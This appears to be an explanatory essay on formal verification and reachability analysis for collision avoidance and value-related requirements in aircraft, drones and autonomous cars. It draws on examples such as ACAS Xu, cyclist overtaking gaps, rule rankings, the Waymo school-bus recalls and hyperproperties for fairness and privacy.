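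In one of these cases, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 ft/min. Another is 1,200 ft higher and 4,000 ft away, and is descending at the same rate. If neither pilot acted, the aircraft would swap heights early and pass more than 700 ft apart vertically. But ACAS X tells the first pilot not to climb. That aircraft levels off, and about 20 seconds later the two nearly collide. A major cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and the developers began improving the estimate.

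The figure of 15 billion is not a count of likely accidents, because grid points do not correspond to how often situations arise in flight and the grid is finer where danger is greater. The model also assumes that the pilot follows each piece of advice forever, although ACAS X would often correct its advice a few seconds later. Other simplifications could hide dangers. The model assumes that both aircraft fly straight, and the comparison omits the points between grid points and the adjustments that ACAS X makes during flight.

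Later work has made such proofs easier to produce. The safe regions are written in one form for the proof and another for fast checking, and transferring the safety result between them originally took over 200 proof steps. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reduces this to 16.

A proof about a system's advice doesn't help in situations where the system gives no advice. In January 2025, a regional jet and a military helicopter collided at low altitude over the Potomac in Washington. Both TCAS and the airliner version of ACAS X suppress instructions to climb or descend at such altitudes. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA's programme manager told a hearing that either system would only have alerted the crew to the other aircraft. In a simulation of the accident, a prototype system for helicopters gave a traffic alert 73 seconds before the collision.

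### The same requirement for neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, also advises turns. Its early prototype needed such a large table that researchers proposed replacing it with 45 small neural networks, which take up about a thousandth of the space. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that wrong advice could steer one aircraft towards the other.

Most studies of these networks check a single output, for example that the network orders a turn when another aircraft is approaching from straight ahead. This does not prove that the aircraft will miss each other, because the advice can change every second and turning takes time. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft together. The definition of a near collision did not have to change when networks replaced the table.

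They round the state to a grid before passing it to the network, so that the network has only finitely many inputs to consider. The analysis then runs backwards:

1. Divide the states that count as a near collision into small sets. The first attempt used 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each set and the advice that led to it, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the network on those earlier states, and discard any in which it would have given different advice.
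4. Repeat until no states remain, which proves this set unreachable, or until the two aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, where an encounter can begin.

In the second case, the analysis has found an encounter that ends in a near collision. Bak and Tran replay it with the original networks, without rounding. If the replay doesn't end in a near collision, they repeat the analysis with a finer grid.

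The task was as easy as possible for the networks, with perfect sensors, a drone that followed all advice immediately, and another aircraft that flew straight at constant speed. The analysis still usually found a near collision within a minute, and the replay confirmed it. In one case, a faster aircraft approaches from behind while the drone is already moving away from the aircraft's path. The network then advises a turn that takes the drone back into that path.

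Researchers had evaluated the networks by simulating 1.5 million encounters and comparing the risk of collision with and without the system. A system can reduce the overall risk and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the specification requires fewer collisions overall or requires that the system never cause one.

Random simulation finds near collisions less reliably than backward analysis does. Under their own assumptions, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions per 1.5 million simulations for aircraft at the same height, and 0.07 for aircraft that started at different heights. In 150 million simulations at the same height, no near collision involved a drone faster than 452 ft/s, while the backward analysis found one at 882 ft/s.

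The analysis can also prove safety. For drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, it took 32 minutes to prove that the networks with rounded inputs prevent every near collision, though it checked for near collisions only once per second. This result is narrow, since 1,000 ft/s is faster than an airliner's usual cruising speed. Slightly below that range, at 964 ft/s, the original networks can cause a near collision. The proof does not apply to networks without rounding, but a manufacturer could build the rounding into the drone.

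### Eight drones that exchange reachable sets

*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) describes an outdoor test of a collision check on a swarm of eight drones. Twice a second, each drone calculates a box that contains the positions it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcasts it by radio. If a drone receives a box that overlaps its own, it brakes and hovers. The check requires no information about the other drone's mission.

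To test the system, Phillips and colleagues ordered the drones to fly to the same point at the same height. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before they would have happened, and avoided every one.

Calculating a box took about 5 milliseconds, but broadcasting it usually took 300 to 500 milliseconds and in the worst case 2.8 seconds. About 40% of the messages never arrived, so Phillips and colleagues chose the time horizon and the interval between messages to allow for five attempts. If losses are independent, at least one of five messages gets through about 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). Each drone had enough computing time to check almost 4,000 others, but the radio network would fail long before that.

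The flights are good evidence that the check works on cheap hardware in wind and with noisy GPS. They don't prove that the swarm is safe, because a drone that receives no messages can't detect a conflict. Each box also depends on the drone's current motion, so it may not reflect a sudden new command until the next check.

### When goals conflict

Drivers can be in conflict even when they are not about to collide. For example, one may want to join a busy motorway while the others want to keep their speed. Damm and colleagues developed a formal model of such conflicts, based on the peace researcher Johan Galtung's view that a conflict involves opposing actions, incompatible goals and inconsistent beliefs.

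In their model, each car has a set of possible actions, a ranked list of goals, and beliefs that may be wrong. It may consider several versions of the world possible, for example one in which the car behind is fast and one in which it is slow. A strategy determines what the car does at each point, given what it believes has happened so far. If both cars have complete information, cars A and B are in conflict when three conditions hold:

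- A can achieve all its goals, Φ_A, if B does what A asks;
- B can achieve all its goals, Φ_B, if A does what B asks;
- together they cannot achieve all the goals in Φ_A ∪ Φ_B.

A car with incomplete information may believe it is in a conflict when it is not. Suppose car A has an obstacle in its lane, and car B is approaching from behind in the next lane. A wants to change lanes after B has passed if B is fast, and before B arrives if B is slow. But A's radar indicates that B is fast, while its lidar indicates that B is slow. No single strategy suits both possibilities, so A believes there is a conflict. If B reports that it is fast and A trusts this report, A can wait for B to pass, and neither car has to give up a goal.

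Damm and colleagues therefore propose resolving conflicts in four stages. The cars first share their observations, then their strategies, then their goals. As a last resort, they negotiate which goals to sacrifice. Each stage requires the cars to cooperate more and give up more privacy.

To find conflicts, their program searches for a run in which a given strategy fails to achieve a goal. If no such run exists, the strategy achieves the goal in every run. This is similar to a reachability check, but for a model with finitely many states. They tried it only on a toy example, in which two cars hop from position to position on a two-lane highway.

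### Two cars at a narrow road

Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, build on this model. In one of their examples, two cars reach a narrow stretch of road at the same time. Each wants to proceed and to avoid a collision. If "proceed" means driving through without waiting, the possible strategies lead to these results:

| Car A | Car B | What happens | Goals A achieves | Goals B achieves |
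|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes | Waits | A drives through first | both | avoids a collision |
| Waits | Goes | B drives through first | avoids a collision | both |
| Goes | Goes | The cars collide | none | none |
| Waits | Waits | Neither car moves | avoids a collision | avoids a collision |

Each car can achieve both of its goals if the other waits, but there is no row where both cars achieve both of their goals, so this is a goal conflict. A check for collisions would reject only the third row. It would accept the fourth, where both cars could wait forever.

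Reachability analysis can determine whether the cars can get into this situation. Suppose the narrow stretch is 20 m long and both cars drive at 10 m/s. If we ignore the length of the cars, they are in the narrow stretch at the same time when their distances from it differ by less than 20 m. If A starts 20 to 40 m away and B starts 70 to 90 m away, the distances differ by at least 30 m, so both can drive through without waiting. If B starts 50 to 70 m away instead, A could be at 40 m and B at 50 m, a difference of only 10 m, so the conflict is reachable.

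This result depends on how the engineer defines "proceed". If each car's goal is only to get through eventually, the first two rows satisfy all the goals and there is no conflict. The cars may still believe there is one, because neither knows whether the other will wait. Sharing their strategies would be enough to correct this belief.

### Searching for value conflicts during design

Rakow and colleagues call a situation a value conflict when every available option compromises some relevant value. For example, a truck driver may slow down to let another truck overtake more quickly. No rule requires this, and the driver loses time, but it helps the traffic behind both trucks.

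To treat this as a conflict between two parties, Rakow and colleagues introduce an imaginary agent whose goals represent the vehicle's social and moral obligations. Unlike another driver, this agent cannot block the vehicle, so the vehicle can always ignore it. They leave open how often a vehicle may do so before it counts as misaligned.

They propose a process in five steps for finding value conflicts while a vehicle is still being designed:

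1. Start with rough, cautious assumptions about what the people affected value.
2. Build a simple model of typical interactions, including each party's goals, beliefs and actions.
3. Use simulation or reachability analysis to find conflicts that can occur in this model.
4. Discuss these scenarios with stakeholders, for example by showing them a simulation.
5. Revise the assumptions and the model, then repeat steps 3 and 4 until they reflect what the stakeholders expect.

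One of their examples is a car that legally overtakes a cyclist but passes uncomfortably close. In step 3, reachability analysis could find every such case in the model, while simulation might miss some.

A value conflict found by this check is less conclusive than a near collision between aircraft. The model and the values are only rough guesses, so Rakow and colleagues describe the results as "potential, but not guaranteed, misalignments". Bak and Tran could confirm a collision by replaying it with the original networks, but confirming a value conflict requires asking people.

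The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it gives no evidence of how many scenarios the analysis would produce or how many of them stakeholders would consider real conflicts. Sorting them could take a lot of work, since even the precise specification for ACAS X led to billions of counterexamples.

Once stakeholders confirm a conflict, designers can try to remove it by changing the vehicle's beliefs, actions or goals. At the narrow road, B could radio A that it intends to wait. A lower speed limit on the approach could give the cars time to agree. A's goal could also allow a ten-second delay. Any one of these changes may be enough to remove the conflict.

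### Domains with value priorities

Manufacturers specify an autonomous vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle can operate safely, such as certain types of road, weather and speed. Rakow and colleagues propose adding value priorities to these conditions. Their value-aligned operational design domains specify which goals the vehicle may sacrifice for which others, when it may make this choice itself, and who takes over when it may not.

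In their example, a car on a highway may trade off emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow as it sees fit, because none of these three goals ranks above the others. The domain has these conditions:

| Condition | Content |
|---|---|
| To enter | The car does not plan to leave the highway within 60 seconds |
| To stay | The car is on the highway in normal traffic, is heading for its set destination, and does not plan to leave within 30 seconds |
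| To ask the driver | The car is 85% confident that the trip will take over 20% longer than planned |
| To hand over control | The car is 70% confident that it must leave the highway within 30 seconds |

The car cannot enter the domain and then immediately leave it, because the limit for entering is 60 seconds and the limit for staying is 30.

The priorities can differ from one domain to another. *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (AIhub, 2025), an article by some of the same researchers, gives the example of a passenger on the way to an important meeting, for whom arriving on time may matter more than saving fuel. On a leisure trip, saving fuel may matter more.

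A network of such domains resembles a hybrid automaton, with the conditions as guards and invariants. Reachability analysis could check, for example, whether a car can leave one domain when it meets the conditions for no other and the driver has too little time to take over. Rakow and colleagues want the car to prepare a fallback manoeuvre for failed handovers. The check would need precise definitions of terms such as "normal traffic", but not a theory of values.

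### Which goal should give way?

Reachability analysis can show that two goals, as engineers have encoded them, clash in a situation that the vehicles can reach, but not which goal should take priority. To decide that, Damm and colleagues assign a weight to each combination of goals, and they say the weights have to reflect morality, ethics and law. In their highway example, avoiding a collision has the highest weight, and car B may keep its speed while car A waits because B is in the fast lane. With different weights, B would have to slow down for A, even though the reachable states would be the same. If the cars cannot agree, the algorithm ends without a resolution, and Damm and colleagues note that an outside arbiter would have to settle the conflict.

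The analysis also can't show that the encoding is right. In the narrow road example, both definitions of "proceed" are precise enough to check, but only one produces a conflict. The engineer has to find out which one matches what the passengers want.

On many narrow roads, a sign gives priority to traffic from one direction. Engineers can add this rule to the specification and prove that a car approaching from the other direction always waits when it should. The proof would work just as well if the road authority had put up the signs the other way round.

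## What must be decided before a value can be checked?

The road authority has to decide who goes first on a narrow road before anyone can prove that cars wait when they should. A requirement such as "do not intimidate cyclists" takes more decisions, because a vehicle's model contains quantities such as position and speed, but not intimidation.

### From a value to a number

Rakow and colleagues describe how designers can build values into a vehicle. They express the values as goals with priorities, then turn the goals into rules and constraints that limit what the planner may do. A reachability check also needs a condition that sensors can measure, and a threshold that separates acceptable states from unacceptable ones. For a car that overtakes a cyclist legally but uncomfortably close, the steps could be:

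| Step | Example | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Cyclists should feel comfortable on the road | Whose comfort counts |
| Goal | Overtake without causing discomfort | How much travel time this is worth |
| Rule | Leave enough room when passing | Whether to regulate room, speed, noise or all of them |
| Measurable condition | Sideways gap between car and bicycle | Which points to measure between, and when |
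| Threshold | At least 1.5 m | How much discomfort is acceptable, and to how many cyclists |

The same value can lead to different goals. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, point out that one person may defend a polluting factory because it brings jobs to the community, while another opposes it because pollution harms the same community. Similarly, concern for a cyclist could mean overtaking quickly, to be gone sooner, or slowly, to make less noise and wind.

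The choice of measuring points affects how much room the cyclist gets. If a car's mirror sticks out 0.2 m, a cyclist 1.5 m from the car's body is only 1.3 m from the mirror.

Spanish traffic rules require drivers to leave a gap of at least 1.5 m when overtaking a cyclist, according to *Motor vehicles overtaking cyclists on two-lane rural roads*. Suppose a car plans to pass at 1.6 m but may stray from its path by 0.2 m. The reachable gaps then run from 1.4 to 1.8 m, so a reachability check does not prove that the car obeys the rule. The car has to plan a gap of at least 1.7 m, or 2.0 m if the cyclist may also swerve 0.3 m towards it.

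### What cyclists accept

Finding a threshold that reflects comfort requires asking cyclists. *Drivers’ and cyclists’ safety perceptions in overtaking maneuvers* (Rasch, Moll and colleagues, 2022) used ratings from eight cyclists on two rural roads near Valencia. Whenever a car overtook them, the cyclists pressed one of five coloured buttons on the handlebars, from green for very low risk to black for very high risk. Lasers on the bicycle measured the gap and the car's relative speed. Small gaps and high speeds made the cyclists feel less safe.

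This feeling has a physical basis. Rasch and colleagues cite measurements showing that the air pushes and then pulls on a cyclist as a car passes, which can make the cyclist wobble or fall. These forces are stronger when the car is closer or faster. They also cite studies of group riding, in which cyclists perceived more risk in single file than side by side, and the last rider perceived the most. A single number for all cyclists would not reflect these differences.

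The eight cyclists were all men with experience on rural roads, and their average age was 23. Their ratings are little evidence of what a child or a nervous beginner would accept. Strelow, in *How motorized vehicles overtake*, describes a larger field study in which 38 people cycled along two routes in Braunschweig, Germany, and rated their comfort aloud after each pass. *Real vs. simulated*, which also reports on 38 cyclists, compares ratings from real traffic with ratings from simulated conditions. This comparison matters because Rakow and colleagues suggest showing simulated conflicts to stakeholders during the design process. If people find a simulated pass less frightening than a real one, the resulting threshold will be too low.

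Expectations also depend on the road. Cyclists expect to be safer on roads with cycle lanes or a 30 km/h speed limit, according to the University of Freiburg's *New study on expectations and reality of safe overtaking maneuvers* (2022), so the same gap might seem acceptable on one street but not on another.

Ratings do not directly give a threshold. The statistical model that Rasch and colleagues use treats each rating as a rough report of an underlying feeling of risk, which depends on the measurements and on the individual. It predicts how likely each rating is for a given pass. Someone must then choose the worst acceptable rating and the share of cyclists who should give that rating or a better one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of an acceptable rating is

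p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = 2d − 0.05v − 0.5,

where d is the gap in metres and v the car's speed in km/h. The required gap then depends on both the speed and the chosen share:

| Speed of the car | Acceptable to 50% | Acceptable to 80% | Acceptable to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.0 m | 1.7 m | 2.5 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 m | 2.2 m | 3.0 m |
| 70 km/h | 2.0 m | 2.7 m | 3.5 m |

Reachability analysis can easily handle such a threshold. The unsafe set now contains every state in which the car is beside the cyclist and the gap is below the threshold for the car's current speed. If the planned gap is 2.2 m at 50 km/h, with the same error of 0.2 m, the actual gap could be as small as 2.0 m, which satisfies the 1.5 m rule but not the 80% threshold. If the car slows to 40 km/h, the threshold falls to 1.94 m and the proof succeeds. At 70 km/h, a gap between 1.5 and 2.0 m is legal, but fewer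 than half the cyclists would accept it.

Rakow and colleagues suggest varying the lighting and road surface when showing such cases to stakeholders, who might then mention spray, noise or a blocked view. An engineer could add a separate threshold for wet roads or darkness, but would need ratings collected in those conditions. The model by Rasch and colleagues includes none of these factors.

A wider gap can also move the discomfort to someone else. Rasch and colleagues analysed ratings from 18 drivers who overtook a robot cyclist on a Swedish airfield while a balloon car approached from the other direction. All 18 worked for Autoliv or Veoneer, which make car safety technology. The drivers felt less safe when the oncoming car was only a short time away.

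One of the Spanish roads has lanes 3.2 m wide. If the cyclist takes up the outer metre, a car 1.8 m wide that passes with a gap of 1.5 m between them extends 1.1 m into the oncoming lane. With a gap of 3 m, the whole car is in the oncoming lane. The designer therefore has to decide how much of the driver's comfort to give up for the cyclist's, or make the car wait until the road is clear.

### The judgement inside "safe distance"

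A safe following distance depends on what people are willing to accept, as comfort does, though it seems more objective. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, requires drivers to keep "a sufficient distance" from the vehicle in front in case it suddenly slows or stops. Rizaldi (2019), in *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, notes that most verification methods cannot use this rule without a concrete number.

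Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a framework that Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, in *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, call influential, gives a formula:

d = vᵣρ + aρ²/2 + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B).

Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car, v_f is the speed of the front car, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During its response time, the rear car may accelerate at up to a, then it brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

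Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m before it brakes, by which time it could be doing 21 m/s, and then needs 55.1 m to stop. The front car needs 25 m, so the required distance is 40.4 m. Other values of b give these results:

| Braking assumed for the rear car | Required distance | Time to cover it at 20 m/s |
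|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 40.4 m | 2.0 s |
| 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 1.1 s |
| 8 m/s² | 12.8 m | 0.6 s |

Tests can show how hard a car can brake, but not how hard it should have to. A low value of b allows for wet roads and spares the passengers hard braking, but the car leaves a larger gap, so fewer cars fit on the road. With cars 4.5 m long, a lane can carry about 1,600 cars per hour at 20 m/s if b is 4 m/s², and about 2,700 if b is 6 m/s². The choice of b therefore affects how long other people spend in traffic.

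The formula also assumes that the front car needs some distance to stop. If that car hits a fallen tree and stops instantly, the rear car needs a gap of 47 m instead of 22 m when b is 6 m/s². Using the shorter gap means accepting this risk, as most human drivers do.

Those who don't choose these values often choose a distance directly. Rizaldi criticises an earlier study's assumed safe distance of 5 m as merely a heuristic. With b at 6 m/s² and the other values as above, 5 m is enough only at speeds up to 5.9 m/s, or 21 km/h.

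### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Many traffic rules concern the order of events, which engineers can express in temporal logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators such as G, "always", F, "eventually", and U, "until", to ordinary logic. Mehdipour and colleagues give a simple example, which in more readable notation is

G(on_road → (slowing U on_pavement)).

The formula means that whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the car slows down until the pedestrian reaches the pavement. Taken literally, it applies even to a pedestrian two kilometres away. A car that has already stopped can't slow down any further, so it violates the formula while it waits. The operator U also requires the pedestrian to reach the pavement eventually, so if they never do, the car violates the formula whatever it does. To avoid these unintended consequences, an engineer would have to limit the distance, count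 a stationary car as slowing, and use a weaker form of "until".

Plain LTL covers only the order of events. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, such as stopping within five seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Mehdipour and colleagues find is the most popular for traffic rules, also works with measured quantities. It can calculate by how much a run satisfies or violates a rule, a number called the robustness. If a car must always leave a cyclist 1.5 m and its smallest gap is 1.4 m, the robustness is −0.1 m. This shows how far the car was from the threshold, but not how much the missing 10 cm mattered to the cyclist.

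Rizaldi translates German overtaking rules in two stages. The first produces LTL formulas whose basic terms have no definition yet, such as

G(overtaking → sufficient_clearance).

The second stage defines each term precisely. Even "overtaking" requires a geometric description of the lanes, their boundaries and the area each vehicle occupies. A computer can then check whether a recorded or planned drive satisfies the formulas.

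This procedure separates the structure of a rule from most of the judgements in it. Two people who disagree about whether 1.5 or 2 m is enough can still use the same formula. The version of the German rule that Rizaldi quotes also requires drivers not to endanger anyone behind them when they pull out, not to obstruct the road user they overtake, and to return to the right lane as soon as possible. Someone must choose how much the other driver may have to brake to define "obstruct", and how large a gap the car needs before it moves back in to define "as soon as possible".

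Courts have already made some of these choices. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a set of motorway rules, written in metric temporal logic, that draws on court decisions as well as the German traffic code and the Vienna Convention. But a court judges a particular case after the event, while an engineer has to choose a definition that covers all future cases.

### Ranking the rules

Sometimes a car can't satisfy every rule at once. Mehdipour and colleagues give an example ranking in which keeping clear of pedestrians comes before staying in lane, which comes before observing the speed limit. They find that only a few studies deal with such priorities and that there is no consensus on how strictly autonomous vehicles should follow the rules.

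A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order. Each rule assigns a number to a run for how badly the run violates it. The planner compares the runs on the highest rule first and uses a lower rule only to break ties. For example, a car behind a cyclist on a narrow road with a solid centre line may have three options:

| Option | Missing clearance | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
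| Stay behind | 0 m | 0 m | 60 s |
| Pass within the lane | 0.3 m | 0 m | 0 s |
| Pass across the line | 0 m | 0.5 m | 0 s |

If the priorities are, in order, keeping clearance from the cyclist, not crossing the line, and avoiding delay, the car stays behind the cyclist. If clearance stays first but avoiding delay ranks above not crossing the line, the car crosses the line to pass. If not crossing the line comes first, then avoiding delay, then clearance, the car squeezes past the cyclist.

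A strict order can lead to extreme results. If clearance comes first, the car would follow the cyclist for an hour rather than pass one centimetre too close. Weights allow a compromise. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) has a regulator write rules for a robot in STL and give each rule a weight, then calculates a score from the robot's recorded runs. But the score adds up quantities with different units. Suppose each missing 10 cm of clearance adds one penalty point, and so does each 10 seconds of delay. Passing within the lane then adds three points and staying behind adds six, so the car passes too close. If each missing 10 cm adds three points instead, passing too close adds nine points, so the car stays behind. The weights therefore set how many seconds of delay count the same as a centimetre of missing clearance.

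An engineer can find the states that a ranking has to cover by treating breaking any of the rules as unsafe and computing the backward reachable set.

### Robotaxis and school buses

A wrong ranking contributed to a series of traffic violations by Waymo's robotaxis in 2025. The rule they broke was not in dispute, since all 50 US states require vehicles to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*).

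NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car stopped for a school bus but then drove around it, close to students getting off. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars were supposed to stay stopped for school buses but also to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. If the software classified a waiting car as blocking the bus, the car drove on.

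The cars already had features to avoid blocking priority vehicles, but the problem appeared only when an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predict what others will do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus. A ranking can therefore be wrong for a long time without causing a violation, until a change elsewhere in the software makes two rules conflict.

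Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to this behaviour. In November 2025 it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over not blocking other vehicles. It issued a formal recall in December.

But the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed. A proof that the car always waits when its software registers active signals would not have ruled out this violation, because the wrong answer came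 from a person outside the model.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March 2026, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports.

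None of these cars would have failed a test that only counted collisions. The rule requires drivers to wait even when the road looks clear, because a child may step out from behind the bus.

Waymo also says that its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company cites more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin before the school district reduced the number. Waymo's cars had committed at least two dozen there by January 2026. These totals do not show who is safer, since there are far more human drivers and the article does not give the number of encounters with school buses for either group. Even with those numbers, someone would still have to decide whether breaking the rule less often than people do is good enough.

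### Does precision clarify a value or replace it?

One argument for writing down thresholds is that the choice is made anyway. Every car that overtakes a cyclist leaves some gap, even if nobody has specified it. A cyclists' association can argue for 2 m if a manufacturer publishes a threshold of 1.5 m, but it has no number to dispute if the gap simply results from how a neural network learned to drive. The RSS formula similarly makes the assumptions about braking explicit, and Waymo was able to identify a ranking that was wrong. Tzeng and Dignum consider concrete definitions essential for linking abstract values to behaviour.

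But they also warn that values are hard to measure objectively, that a fixed objective can oversimplify ethical questions, and that a definition that works today may become outdated. In the overtaking example, the model by Rasch and colleagues uses quantities that a car's sensors can estimate. A manufacturer could get a good predicted rating from gap and speed even if its cars soak cyclists with spray. Some values, such as fairness, may not correspond to a threshold on any single drive.

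A minimum can also become a target. Many human drivers leave cyclists more room than the law requires. A planner that saves time wherever the rules allow it could pass every cyclist at exactly 1.7 m, the smallest planned gap that guarantees 1.5 m with an error of up to 0.2 m. Cyclists could then have less room on average than before, even though no car breaks the rule.

The way a rule is scored also matters, because it can affect whether a system appears to have improved. After Sakano and colleagues used their scores to guide retraining of two systems, one in a racing game and one controlling a mobile robot, the total robustness improved for all six rules, but the worst violation became less severe for only three.

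Rakow and colleagues suggest defining some value-based goals by how often a system must meet them, for example by requiring a car to put the environment before efficiency for more than half the distance it drives. An engineer can check this by adding a distance counter to the model. But a car could meet the requirement by putting the environment first on flat roads, where saving energy adds little time, and not on hills.

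These problems are good reasons to revise the thresholds, but omitting the thresholds would not solve them, because the car would still have to choose a gap. Rakow and colleagues propose letting people report behaviour they dislike once the vehicles are on the road, so that developers can compare the reports with the vehicle's logs. If a cyclist reports feeling intimidated and the log contains only distance and speed, the cause may remain unclear. The developers would then have to record light, road surface and spray before they could find a better threshold.

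## Which value-related properties are not sets of states to avoid?

A minimum gap to a cyclist may be hard to choose, but once someone has chosen it, one moment of one drive is enough to break it. Other value-related requirements do not correspond to a set of states in this way, for different reasons:

| Requirement | Why no single state of the car breaks it |
|---|---|
| Treat pedestrians equally | It compares one drive with another |
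| Put the environment before speed for over half the distance | It depends on the whole drive |
| Share risk fairly among road users | It depends on how likely and how severe each collision is |
| Respect the people the car meets | Respect is not a quantity in the car's model |
| Drive the way residents want | Residents disagree and may change their minds |

### Comparing one drive with another

Suppose a car's software recognises a person on foot from 30 m away, but a person in a wheelchair only from between 22 and 30 m. The car is travelling at 10 m/s and brakes at 2.5 m/s², so it needs 20 m to stop. It stops 10 m short of the person on foot and 2 to 10 m short of the person in the wheelchair. A check for collisions accepts both drives, and the unequal treatment can be found only by comparing them.

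Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed a theory of requirements that compare runs. They model a system as the set T of all its possible runs. An ordinary requirement is a set P of acceptable runs, and a hyperproperty H is a set of acceptable sets of runs. The system satisfies them if

T ⊆ P (ordinary requirement) or T ∈ H (hyperproperty).

With a hyperproperty, whether one run is acceptable can depend on which other runs the system has.

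One example is noninterference, a privacy requirement that secret inputs must not affect what outsiders observe. Suppose a robotaxi stores its passenger's medical condition and broadcasts its planned speed to nearby cars. A broadcast of 12 m/s reveals nothing by itself. But if, in the same traffic, the taxi broadcasts 12 m/s for passengers with a heart condition and 14 m/s for everyone else, any recipient can tell who is ill. The violation consists of two runs with the same traffic and different broadcasts.

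Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if every violation shows up in the beginnings of at most k runs, and nothing that happens later or in other runs can undo it. They prove that checking a system for such a hyperproperty is equivalent to checking k copies of the system, running side by side, for an ordinary safety property. *Property Directed Self Composition* (2019) applies this construction, known as self-composition, to programs and gives noninterference as an example with two copies.

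For equal treatment, the first copy of the car meets the person on foot and the second meets the person in the wheelchair. The combined state is (d, v, d′, v′), where d and d′ are the distances to the two people and v and v′ are the speeds. If the stopping distances may differ by at most 1 m, the unsafe set is

{ (d, v, d′, v′) : v = v′ = 0 and |d − d′| > 1 }.

The combined system can reach d = 10 and d′ = 2, so the car fails.

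The two copies must also share their disturbances. Suppose the car recognises both people at 30 m, but its braking varies from 2 to 3 m/s² with the road surface, so it stops 5 to 13.3 m short of them. On the same surface, both copies stop at the same distance. A tool that stores only the two ranges could combine 5 m from one copy with 13.3 m from the other and report a difference of 8.3 m, which is a false alarm. Zonotopes can reduce this problem, because one generator can represent the shared disturbance in both copies.

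The copies may also reach the same place at different times, which makes them harder to compare. *Relational Differential Dynamic Logic* (2019) extends a proof system for hybrid systems with a rule that stretches time, so that an engineer can line up two runs before comparing them. Analyzing two copies also takes more computing time, because they have twice as many variables as one.

Self-composition removes the mathematical obstacle, but people still have to agree on which differences between pedestrians should not matter. Most people would want a car to leave more room for a small child than for an adult. Requiring equality can also make things worse for some people without helping anyone. A car that always starts braking 22 m away stops 2 m short of both people in the example, which satisfies the requirement.

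### When two copies are not enough

Suppose a city requires robotaxis to stop equally often for people on foot and people in wheelchairs, and at least 95% of the time for both groups. If a car fails to stop for wheelchair users on ten drives, that does not prove a violation, because stopping on 190 other drives would bring its rate to 95%. Clarkson and Schneider use the same reasoning for the mean response time of a computer service over all its runs. Any finite collection of slow runs could belong to a system with enough fast ones to offset them, so no fixed number of copies of the system can reveal a violation.

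They also note that a limit on the longest response time in every run would be an ordinary safety property. Similarly, the city could require the car to stop for everyone on every drive. This requirement is easier to check but much stricter, and a car that doesn't meet it might still treat both groups equally.

Checking a rate requires probabilities, which a reachable set does not contain. *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical System* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2019) treats probabilistic fairness as a hyperproperty and checks it statistically. If both groups' stopping rates are near 95%, 1,000 independent simulated drives per group are enough to estimate the difference between the rates to within about 2 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The estimate is valid only for the mix of situations in the simulator.

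Someone also has to choose which rates to compare. If wheelchair users cross at traffic lights more often than other people do, equal rates overall could hide unequal rates at crossings without lights. Running more simulations would not settle which comparison is fair.

Some privacy requirements are difficult for a different reason, which is that they require another run to exist. A passenger might want to be able to deny being ill. This requires that a healthy passenger could also have caused whatever outsiders observe. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a programmer removes the first two options, the program always outputs the secret. Removing runs has broken the requirement, which cannot happen with a safety property.

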